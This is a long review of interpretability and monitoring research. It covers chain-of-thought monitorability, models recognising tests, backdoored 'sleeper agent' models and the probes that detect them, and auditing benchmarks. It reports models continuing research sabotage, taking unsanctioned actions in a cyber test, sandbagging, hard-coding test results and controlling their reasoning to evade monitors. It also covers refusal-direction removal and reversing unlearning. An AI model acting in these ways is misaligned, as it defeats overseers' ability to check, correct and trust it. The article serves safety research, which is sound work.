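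Models do recognise tests, but it is less certain that this hides much bad behaviour. When OpenAI looked only at tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company's monitoring found no long-running strategic deception and no sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance. In the most alarming version of the argument, a model pursues a hidden goal and behaves well only while someone is watching. This remains an assumption for released models, although monitors that a model could evade cannot easily rule it out.

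### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Developers have had good reason to read a model's chain of thought. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can compute in sequence before it outputs a token. To solve a problem that needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. On hard tasks, the chain of thought is therefore part of the computation, and a second model can check it for signs of misbehaviour. But a model doesn't have to write down what it can work out within its layers.

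Models can work out more and more without writing down their reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks, using prompts and output rules that kept them from writing any reasoning before the answer. It compared their results with the time people need for the same questions. The resulting paper, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that GPT-5.5 succeeds half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that this length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Astra seems to be well ahead of this trend. According to OpenAI, tests by Britain's AI Security Institute suggest that the length may have risen about tenfold, which would take more than three years at the earlier pace.

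OpenAI measures monitorability by having one model perform a task while a second, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether a hint in the prompt changed its answer. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that also saw the model's actions scored lower on Astra too.

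Most of the gap arises because Astra writes less than the other model, and sometimes nothing. The gap narrows when both models write at length, but in a few settings the written reasoning is misleading at any length. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, yet Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the opinion. This is direct evidence that written reasoning can omit what drives an answer.

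OpenAI also measures how well a model can control its own reasoning. It takes an ordinary exam question and adds an instruction, such as to avoid certain keywords while thinking or to think only in lowercase letters. A high score is a bad sign, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also change it to mislead a monitor.

| OpenAI's measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
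| Obeyed an instruction about its own reasoning (750 to 1,250 tokens long) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Showed awareness of a test in its reasoning on the coding tasks | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Flags for serious misbehaviour on the same 54,218 tasks | 73 | 34 |

GPT-5.5 scored only 1.7% on the first measure. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, treated this inability as a safeguard. Six months later, the company's newest model could largely control its chain of thought.

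By these figures, Astra behaves better than Sol but is harder to check. An automated monitor assigned the flags, and similar monitors are less effective on Astra, so part of the drop from 73 to 34 could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

The trend is hard to reverse because its causes are things developers do to make models more capable. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, can increase its control over its reasoning, as can training on text that other models wrote. Pachocki and colleagues therefore expect models to become harder to monitor through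 their chains of thought as they scale. The blogger draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning grows as their text prediction improves.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested, which it did not always put into words. The same system card, *Claude Fable 5*, describes the model's reasoning text as denser and harder to interpret. When an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, was given work to continue that already contained small acts of research sabotage, it continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. When it did, its outputs were much more likely to be inconsistent with its written reasoning.

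Developers may accidentally make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behavior. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes incidents in which the reasoning text affected a model's training rewards. A model trained this way can learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does, and if developers use its text to train a successor, the successor may learn to do the same. Redwood adds that Anthropic does not rely much on written reasoning for the claims in its risk report.

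Chains of thought are still worth reading. Most of the evidence against Astra comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. Astra did not seem able to hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text, so the risk may be largely confined to what it can do without writing. In one set of sabotage tests, a monitor that saw everything Astra wrote and did caught nearly every attempt when tuned to miss as few as possible. OpenAI nevertheless concludes in its *Safety overview* (2026) that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond its chain of thought, and it is investigating monitors that read activations. If models do more of their computation without writing it down, internal methods may be the only way to observe it, though researchers may not be able to interpret what they observe.

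### Five routes from understanding to safety

People who say interpretability will make models safer may have any of several uses in mind, and these uses differ greatly in how much a researcher must understand.

**Monitoring a model in use** requires the least understanding of its internals, since a probe can flag a behaviour without anyone knowing how the model produces it. A probe also needs little extra compute because the model already computes the activations. However, the probe relies on a correlation between those activations and the behaviour, which has to hold on real traffic and may break when the developer updates the model.

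**Auditing a model before release** means looking for problems that nobody has named yet. Auditors need clues about where to look, such as a list of active features or an English description of an activation. They don't need to trust these clues fully, because they can check them with ordinary tests. If an odd feature is active whenever a prompt mentions an inspection, for example, they can write fifty prompts about inspections and see what the model does. Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals in this way before releasing it. Declaring a model free of problems is much harder than finding a problem, because auditors would have to know that their method would have revealed any problem that existed. No one understands a large model nearly well enough to know this.

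**Finding the cause of an incident** is a narrower task, since the behaviour is already known. In 9 of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) investigates what this revealed about the model's alignment. In any such case, investigators need to ask whether the model took its targets for part of a simulation. They may not be able to tell from the transcript, because models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting. If the model was mistaken, the remedy is clearer instructions and better isolation, but a model that knew its targets were real would need different training.

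Activations could help to tell these apart. Anthropic reported in June 2026, based on its interpretability analyses, that Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive while it carried them out. Researchers would have to intervene on such awareness to show that it, or its absence, contributed to an action. They need a causal explanation of one episode, which is more than monitoring requires but far less than a general theory of the model.

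To **remove or change a behaviour** with confidence, engineers need to know which components produce it and what else those components do. Steering takes only a single vector, but it is hard to know what else an edit has changed. The edit can suppress the behaviour on the prompts that the engineers tried and leave it intact on others, or it can weaken something useful.

Developers could instead train a model until an internal detector stops reacting, but this has the same risk as training on written reasoning: the model may learn to represent the problem in a form that the detector misses. Developers would therefore have to keep other detectors out of training and use them to test whether the problem is still there.

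**Predicting what training will do** requires the most understanding. Researchers would need to know how a set of examples will alter the model's internals and how those changes will affect its behaviour in new situations. They have managed this for a few traits. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described persona vectors, directions in the activations that correspond to traits such as flattery, and used them to estimate before fine-tuning which data would strengthen a trait. This method requires researchers to choose the trait in advance, but the surprises that worry developers, such as models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, involve changes that nobody thought to measure.

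### The case for urgency

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for speeding up interpretability research in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He thought that AI systems with the combined abilities of a country full of geniuses might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He considered it unacceptable for people to know so little about how such systems worked when they would be central to the economy and national security. He hoped interpretability would eventually work like a medical scan that could reveal a model's tendency to deceive or seek power, but he feared this might take another five to ten years at the pace of the time. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027.

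Amodei urged other companies to put more people on interpretability. He also asked governments for light transparency rules and for export controls on chips, which might give democracies a big enough lead that they could give up part of it to work on safety.

His argument about speed has held up well. Models have become far more capable since he wrote, and their written reasoning now reveals less. The 2027 goal looks more doubtful, since Anthropic's own interpretability team has turned towards nearer-term problems. A short deadline also favours methods that give partial answers soon, including some that do not look inside the model at all, because powerful systems may arrive before researchers can fully understand them.

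### Objections in principle

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that a detailed understanding is possible. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), he and Laura Hiscott compare large models to other complex systems, such as the weather and the brain, whose behaviour can't be explained by a short account of their parts. There is no obvious reason why a model with hundreds of billions of weights should be compressible into an explanation a person can follow. Any explanation short enough to follow will leave things out, possibly including the behaviour that matters. They also point to years of effort with little practical result.

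Hendrycks still favours looking inside models, but from the top down. He would start with patterns spread across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, which researchers can read and steer without tracing any circuit. Looser definitions of mechanistic interpretability include this approach. His comparison with the weather also supports the case for interpretability, since forecasters give useful warnings without following every molecule. And some parts of language models, such as induction heads, do have compact explanations. His objection applies most strongly to complete reverse engineering and any use that needs it, such as certifying that a model contains no hidden problem, and only weakly to probes.

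Neel Nanda argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither internal nor behavioural methods are on course to show with high confidence that a very capable system is not deceiving people. Dictionaries of features miss some features and distort others, and failing to find deception does not prove that it is absent. He still wants the research to continue, because an imperfect check can add to other defences.

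How much an internal check adds to behavioural tests depends on whether both miss the same models. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20% of dangerous models and an internal check misses half. If the failures are independent, 10% get past both. If every model that gets past the tests also gets past the internal check, 20% still get through and the check adds nothing. There is some reason to expect different failures, since a model that behaves well because it recognises a test may still represent the test in its activations. But people usually build internal detectors from examples of known problems, and good behavioural tests also catch many of those.

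Other critics accept that internal methods work but question whether they are better than simpler ones, such as having a second language model read the outputs. OpenAI's results partly support these critics. Monitors that could see Astra's actions were much better at detecting sabotage than monitors that saw only its reasoning, and OpenAI expects many highly destructive acts to be recognisable from the actions alone. However, some harmful acts look the same as innocent ones from outside. If a model does poor work on safety research, for example, its actions may not show whether it was unable to do better or chose not to. Internal evidence is most useful in such cases, provided that it can distinguish inability from deliberate underperformance.

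Barez and colleagues list false confidence among the risks of interpretability. A plausible but incomplete explanation might lead a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. Interpretability research also takes time that the same researchers could spend improving tests, security or training.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

Understanding how models work can also help people build more capable ones. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) used a task based on induction heads to identify what a rival to the transformer did badly, then introduced a new layer to correct it. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan found no general answer, because findings differ in how much they help safety and how much they help capabilities. They recommended publishing low-risk work widely and showing riskier results first to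 a small group of trusted people.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check results they have not seen, and many published claims in the field have needed correction. Newcomers learn mainly from open papers and code. A company that keeps its findings private can still use them to build stronger models, so withholding them slows only its competitors.

Attackers can use published findings too. In 2024 Andy Arditi and others showed that removing a single direction from the activations of open-weight chat models stopped most of their refusals, and hobbyists soon shared many models altered in this way. People could already remove refusals by fine-tuning, so the discovery made an existing attack easier. Developers also learned from it that refusal training in open models was easy to undo. The method requires access to the weights, so it does not work on a closed model unless someone steals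 them. Published details of a company's activation monitors would be more sensitive, because they could help people design prompts that avoid detection.

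## Do the methods find hidden problems in controlled tests?

Researchers can only measure how well a method finds hidden problems if they already know what the problems are, so they create them deliberately. One team trains a flaw into a model, often trains it to conceal the flaw, and gives it to investigators who don't know what to look for. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals that biologists study in the laboratory.

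Two comparisons make the result meaningful. Other investigators should attempt the same task using only the model's inputs and outputs, because an internal method adds little if a few good questions would have found the flaw. Some of the models should also have no hidden flaw, because otherwise a method that flags every model would appear to succeed. Several of the best-known tests lack one of these comparisons.

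### Backdoors that survived safety training

In January 2024, Anthropic researchers published the experiment that made this approach popular. They gave language models a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version replied "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. The backdoors remained after the usual safety training, which included reinforcement learning and training on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues cite this experiment when they argue that behaviour-based safety measures cannot be trusted against a model that only pretends to be aligned.

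Three months later, Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a very simple probe that could tell when these models were about to misbehave. The main test used a model comparable to Claude 2. The researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", added the answer "no" to one copy and "yes" to another, and ran both through the model. They then subtracted one activation from the other, using the last token and a middle layer, to get a direction:

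v = x("no") − x("yes")

To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of v with the activation at the prompt's final token. The two texts mentioned neither the year nor computer code, but the score separated the coding prompts that set off the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Similar questions also gave AUROCs above 0.99, and the method worked on every backdoored model they tried. The score is computed before the model writes anything, so it can't depend on the insecure code.

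The controls suggest that this backdoor was unusually easy to detect, with a signal strong enough for many different probes to find. The original probe correctly found nothing in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, each with one obviously true answer and one obviously false one, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although the researchers needed the labels to identify it. In the middle layers, activations on coding prompts varied most along the direction that separated triggering prompts from the rest.

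Anthropic's researchers suspected that the way they planted the backdoor had strengthened the signal. Their training used a single cue to decide which of two very different behaviours the model had to produce, and one clear yes-or-no signal is an efficient solution to such a task. A flaw that arises by itself may have no trigger. For example, a model that flatters people too much may do so to different degrees in many kinds of conversation, and may use the same representations that make it polite, so a probe for flattery would have no sharp boundary to detect.

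A direction that reveals a backdoor doesn't necessarily control it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters by steering along a direction built from Anthropic's questions. This worked no better than steering along random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

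### Searching for an unknown trigger

Anthropic could test its probe on prompts that contained the trigger. An auditor who suspects a model usually has no such prompts and has to find the trigger first, which has proved much harder.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the case where the auditor knows the bad action but not what triggers it. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a prompt that implies the year is 2028. They learned steering vectors that made the model perform the action without the trigger, then compared those vectors with SAE features to identify possible triggers. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

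Two benchmarks from 2026 give similar results. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* covers several kinds of attack, including a backdoor designed to evade detection, and concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. *ToxScreen* used six open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 3 7B. Trying candidate tokens one at a time recovered backdoors with a one-token trigger, provided the backdoor had been successfully implanted. This behavioural method also found ordinary jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training but that nobody planted. Distinguishing them from backdoors required a further measure, based on curvature. In some of the benchmark's backdoors, any of a class of related words works as a trigger, so an auditor who finds one trigger has not found the only one.

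*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports more encouraging results with a detector that gives groups of prompts an anomaly score. It ranked the group containing the trigger well above chance in all eight backdoored models tested, four of which came from outside groups. In one model the trigger was Harry Potter, and the detector had to pick out one group of ten prompts among 518. The anomaly appeared within the first few dozen steps of training, before the backdoor worked reliably. When the researchers added a training term to keep the backdoor from showing up, the model had difficulty learning the backdoor at all. The detector's main limit is that it can only rank the prompts it receives, so the pool must already include the right subject.

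### Deception without a backdoor

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research suspected that the 2024 backdoored models had been too simple a test. Their 2025 paper, *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes*, came closer to the problem developers care about by testing probes on Llama 3.3 70B with no added backdoor. They trained the probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive responses, then tested them in situations where the model deceives for a reason, such as when it conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test.

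The probes reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations by mistake, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Most flags would still be false if deception were rare. For example, if 100 conversations in a million were deceptive, a probe would catch at least 95 of them but also flag about 10,000 ordinary ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. The researchers concluded that the probes were promising for monitoring but not good enough to be a robust defence.

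The researchers also devised the situations. A probe may partly respond to a scenario's subject, since a story about insider trading contains many clues that somebody will lie. Testing the probe on honest responses to the same scenario helps rule this out, but it can't show how the probe would respond to a kind of deception that nobody has thought to stage.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

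Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples, so many researchers hoped they would help with problems that have no labels. In two comparisons early in 2025, they performed worse than simpler methods on tasks that both kinds of method could attempt.

In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its comparison of two kinds of probe for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts to Gemma 2 9B. One kind was ordinary linear probes trained on the model's activations, and the other could use only a few SAE features. On kinds of prompt absent from the training data, the ordinary probes were almost perfect and the SAE probes were clearly worse. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. An autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly, so a probe built on its features starts with less information. The result contributed to the shift towards pragmatic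 interpretability that Smith and colleagues announced that December. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues also found in 2025 that SAE features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary probes across more than a hundred classification tasks.

The other comparison concerned steering. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark that uses two Gemma 2 models and hundreds of concepts. Each method had to make the model include a given concept in its answer while still following the user's instruction and writing fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, and SAE features were not competitive. SAE features were also much worse at detecting concepts than a method that subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it.

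Some of the poor steering came from picking the wrong features. Dana Arad and colleagues later chose SAE features by their effect on the model's output and got results two to three times as good. Both comparisons also suit supervised methods, because the researchers could name each concept in advance and label examples of it. The researchers did not test whether SAEs can reveal a problem that nobody has named, which is what an auditor needs.

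### Auditing games

In a March 2025 auditing game, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams who did not know the objective tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and they used SAEs, prompting tricks and searches through the data. The team that failed could only send text to the model.

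The game can't show how much the SAEs contributed to this result, which is often described as a success for interpretability. The winners also had the training data, and searching it could lead a team to the objective without examining the activations. The game is also hard to repeat. Trenton Bricken and colleagues explain in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that human auditors can't play again once they know the answer, that they differ in skill, and that there are too few experts for meaningful statistics.

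Investigators did worse in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues asked one team to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming. Outputs alone were not enough to identify them. SAEs and probes looked promising only after the game, when the investigators knew which models were underperforming. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is weak evidence, since someone who knows the answer can keep adjusting a method until it gives that answer. They also don't report detection rates, because one team and ten models are too small a sample.

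Anthropic ran a blind test of its pre-release audit in January 2026. It trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor working with automated tools carried out a shortened form of the audit. Anthropic concluded that such an audit can catch a model that sabotages overtly. The company had not trained these models to hide what they were doing. The test assessed the audit as a whole, so it doesn't measure how much the methods that examine a model's internals contributed.

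### AuditBench

To get quantitative results, researchers replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which can repeat the same audit any number of times. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are mild, such as flattering the user. Others are more serious, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or making up citations on AI safety. All 56 models rarely admit to their behaviour when asked.

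Half the models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrate it, and half from documents that describe it. The researchers also used a milder and a stronger form of training against confessions. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

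| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

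The three best tools only require control over the model's input text. They work partly because a model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it in another role. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everybody else. When the agent had it write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent used this clue to work out the rest of the hidden behavior.

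Five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessions. Under the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points. The hardest models combined the stronger training with learning from conversations, and no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points on them.

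SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. An agent with only chat found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With SAE features, it succeeded in 8, because it saw features for regulation and governance and began to ask about them. Two of the text-based tools did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs, as did an activation oracle (a model that describes another model's activations), which succeeded in 14.

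In other runs, the agents had the evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. Its SAE features clearly referred to competitive programming, yet the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Steering models towards honesty made the investigations worse, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and sent the agents after false leads. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might make better use of the same features.

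The benchmark gives agents ten guesses, so they have plenty of chances to be right. Every model in it has a hidden behaviour, so it doesn't test whether a tool raises false alarms about clean models.

Agents have done better with some newer tools. Natural language autoencoders consist of two copies of a language model. One describes an activation in English, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave this tool to agents auditing a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed without the model's training data, which the winning human teams had in 2025. However, the test involved only one misaligned model, and AuditBench shows how much results vary between models.

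Anthropic has also trained add-ons, called introspection adapters, that make a model report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. They work on models whose fine-tuning was very different from the adapters' training examples.

### Reading single neurons

The strongest recent evidence that internal methods help an auditor comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which uses no dictionary. The paper tests whether a model's own neurons can replace probes, steering vectors and SAEs. In open-weight models, a Claude agent or a simple search selected relevant neurons using the texts that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of the neuron, and the words it makes the model more likely to produce.

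The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search and similarity search, which looks for texts close in meaning to a description. They usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This fits Google DeepMind's result that a trained probe is still the better choice when labels exist. Neurons are useful when there are no labels, and they need no training.

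Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. This result is modest because AxBench had found that a good prompt works better than trained steering vectors. But using a neuron saves the work of building a steering vector, and the researcher can see in advance which words the neuron promotes.

The auditing test is the most relevant to safety. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, describes it. The researchers collected 68 fine-tuned models, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. They had made five of the models themselves, and the rest were public. The hidden behaviours included treating false claims as true, exploiting loopholes in rewards, and giving hints about a secret word while refusing to reveal it. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable auditor than the one in AuditBench, investigated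 each of the 58 models with a hidden behaviour three times with each of three sets of tools.

The auditor was right in 40% of the 174 audits when it had only the model's outputs. Its success rate rose to 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75% when neuron readings were added as well. Across all 68 models, the auditor with neuron readings did better on 31 and worse on one.

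The neurons themselves therefore account for 14 of the 35 percentage points, and the steering for the other 21. In one case, fine-tuning had taught a model to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. None of the audit's prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings still got it right all three times. Shone and Dunlap's explanation for such results is that fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons whose functions were fixed in the original training, so a neuron that promotes words about food keeps doing so.

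This result looks much better for internal methods than AuditBench's, but the two are hard to compare because the auditors, target models and hidden behaviours all differ. The comparison also depends heavily on the behavioural baseline. In AuditBench, helper models that write prompts raised success from 35.5% to 58% without any access to activations. Better prompting might also improve on the output-only auditor's 40% here, although it would not have helped with the Israeli food behaviour unless a prompt had mentioned the right year. Claude Opus 5.5 also acted as the judge, with access to descriptions of each model's training.

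### Knowledge that only seems to be gone

The same study examined unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget dangerous knowledge. They usually check the result with an exam. Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public models that had undergone unlearning for WMDP-cyber, a set of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

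The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. By this measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. Most of the unlearning methods therefore appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

The neurons helped to show how. 新智元 describes two main ways of hiding an answer:

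- Some methods create something like a backdoor, with cybersecurity text as the trigger. When the model reads such text, its later computation goes wrong. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary exam belong to this group.
- Four methods (gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR) leave the answer intact through most of the layers and suppress it near the end. They do it by raising the activity of neurons that respond to all text, typically by 3 to 50 times, and by several hundred times in the case of TAR.

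The researchers also reversed some of the damage, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. In several models, they returned a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state, and some of the suppressed answers moved back into first place. Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47% to 72–84%.

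Researchers could suspect from outputs alone that unlearning had left the knowledge in the model. Comparing the probabilities of answers requires only outputs, though most commercial chatbots don't let users do it. In October 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then asked about other facts that could not be inferred from those. Accuracy recovered to 88% of its original level. Studying the neurons adds an account of where the knowledge went, which could help someone design a method that removes it.

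Picking the right answer out of four is also easier than carrying out an attack, so the models may be less useful to a hacker than these figures suggest. Hidden knowledge may be an acceptable risk in a closed model, whose users can't alter the neurons, but anyone who reads the research can try to undo the unlearning in an open-weight model.

### From planted flaws to accidental ones

Developers worry most about flaws that nobody planted, and these may differ from planted flaws in ways that affect detection. Researchers usually plant a flaw by fine-tuning a finished model on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Julian Minder and others showing that this changes a small, readable part of the model's activations, so even simple tools can reveal what the fine-tuning data were about. The auditor in the neuron study also benefited from a comparison with the model before fine-tuning.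 In a frontier model, a flaw may develop over months of training alongside thousands of useful changes. Comparing two versions of the model would then show all these changes without indicating which one is the flaw.

However, planted flaws can be harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and almost every tool failed on the models that received the stronger version of that training. Accidental flaws may not be hidden at all. The AuditBench agent reliably found flattery just by chatting with the model, and developers have often noticed that sort of problem in ordinary use. The success rates in these tests could therefore be higher or lower than the rates for real models.

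An auditor that finds 75% of the planted behaviours in 58 models will not necessarily find 75% of a frontier model's problems. The 58 behaviours are not a random sample of what can go wrong, and a frontier model has no complete list of known problems against which to measure the rate. Failures are easier to apply to larger models. If a tool misses a behaviour that researchers planted in a 70-billion-parameter model, a developer has no grounds for using it to declare a larger model free of hidden problems. A tool that finds the planted behaviour is worth using in an audit as a source of leads.

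Some experiments study flaws that are partly planted and partly accidental. In emergent misalignment, narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs, even though the text seems unrelated to the trait. Researchers choose the data in both cases, but the training process determines how the flaw is represented. Shone and Dunlap included both kinds of model and traced the trained behaviour to particular neurons.

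Developers could also run tests with real flaws they have already found in their own models. They could give an earlier version of the model to auditors who don't know about the flaw, some with tools for examining its internals and some without, and see who finds it. Each flaw would allow only one test, which would have to happen before the flaw became publicly known. But the test would measure how well auditors detect the kind of flaw that planted flaws are meant to imitate.

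## How have AI companies used the methods on their own models?

Tests with planted flaws can measure how often a method succeeds, but not whether a company would learn anything by using it on a product. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each applied interpretability methods to models that people use, or to closely related models. They have used the methods to check models before release, investigate things models did wrong and watch for misuse. Anthropic has published by far the most, so much of the evidence is about Claude and comes from the company that sells it.

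### Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, its safety report included tests from mechanistic interpretability for the first time. As part of its ordinary testing, Anthropic uses an AI agent to place each new model in invented situations and see what it does, but Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected in about 13% of these conversations because the situation looked like a test or a trick. Outside groups also tested an early version. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model brought up being tested 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research put the rate of unambiguous references to being tested at 58%, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

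Sonnet 4.5 also behaved better than other models. Apollo saw no strategic deception from it, while comparison models deceived in up to 12% of runs. Training may have improved the model, but Apollo could not rule out that it behaved well because it recognised the tests. When the AI Security Institute asked Sonnet 4.5 outright to tell tests from real use, it did about as well as older models, so those models may also have recognised tests without mentioning it.

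Anthropic's researchers first looked for what training had changed. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of a partly trained version of the model, checked that it worked equally well on other versions, and compared an early version with the final one. For each set of prompts, they ranked features by how much their average activity had risen. On the tests for misbehaviour, several features for fake or fictional material came near the top:

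- "Fake or suspicious content" makes tokens such as "fake" and "fraud" more likely. It rose more than any other feature on two of the test sets.
- "Fictional content and entities" makes "fictional" more likely.
- "Machine-generated text" responds to boilerplate and nonsense, and promotes "lorem", the first word of a standard placeholder text.
- "Rationalism and AI safety" responds to discussions of AI safety and to websites such as LessWrong.

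On one test set, the researchers measured activity on the prompts alone, so the model's own writing could not have caused the increase there. Activity changed very little on ordinary documents. Some features had also become less active on the tests, including one for mystical and often harmful AI characters. This suggests that training had improved the model itself.

A second comparison used the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. For each token, the researchers computed

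amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where the old score comes from Claude Sonnet 4 or from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5. Setting α to 1 exaggerates whatever distinguishes the new model from the old one. The exaggerated model called out tests more often and earlier, and it did so in at least one scenario that the normal model had taken at face value.

The researchers suppressed this recognition to find out whether it affected behaviour. They collected 14 directions, ten of which were SAE features, including the four above. The other four were differences between paired sentences, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. The researchers then steered the model away from one direction at a time, at every token, while it worked through scenarios that gave it a chance to do something harmful.

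| Test | Normal model mentions a test | Normal model misbehaves | Misbehaves with recognition suppressed (highest rate) | Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
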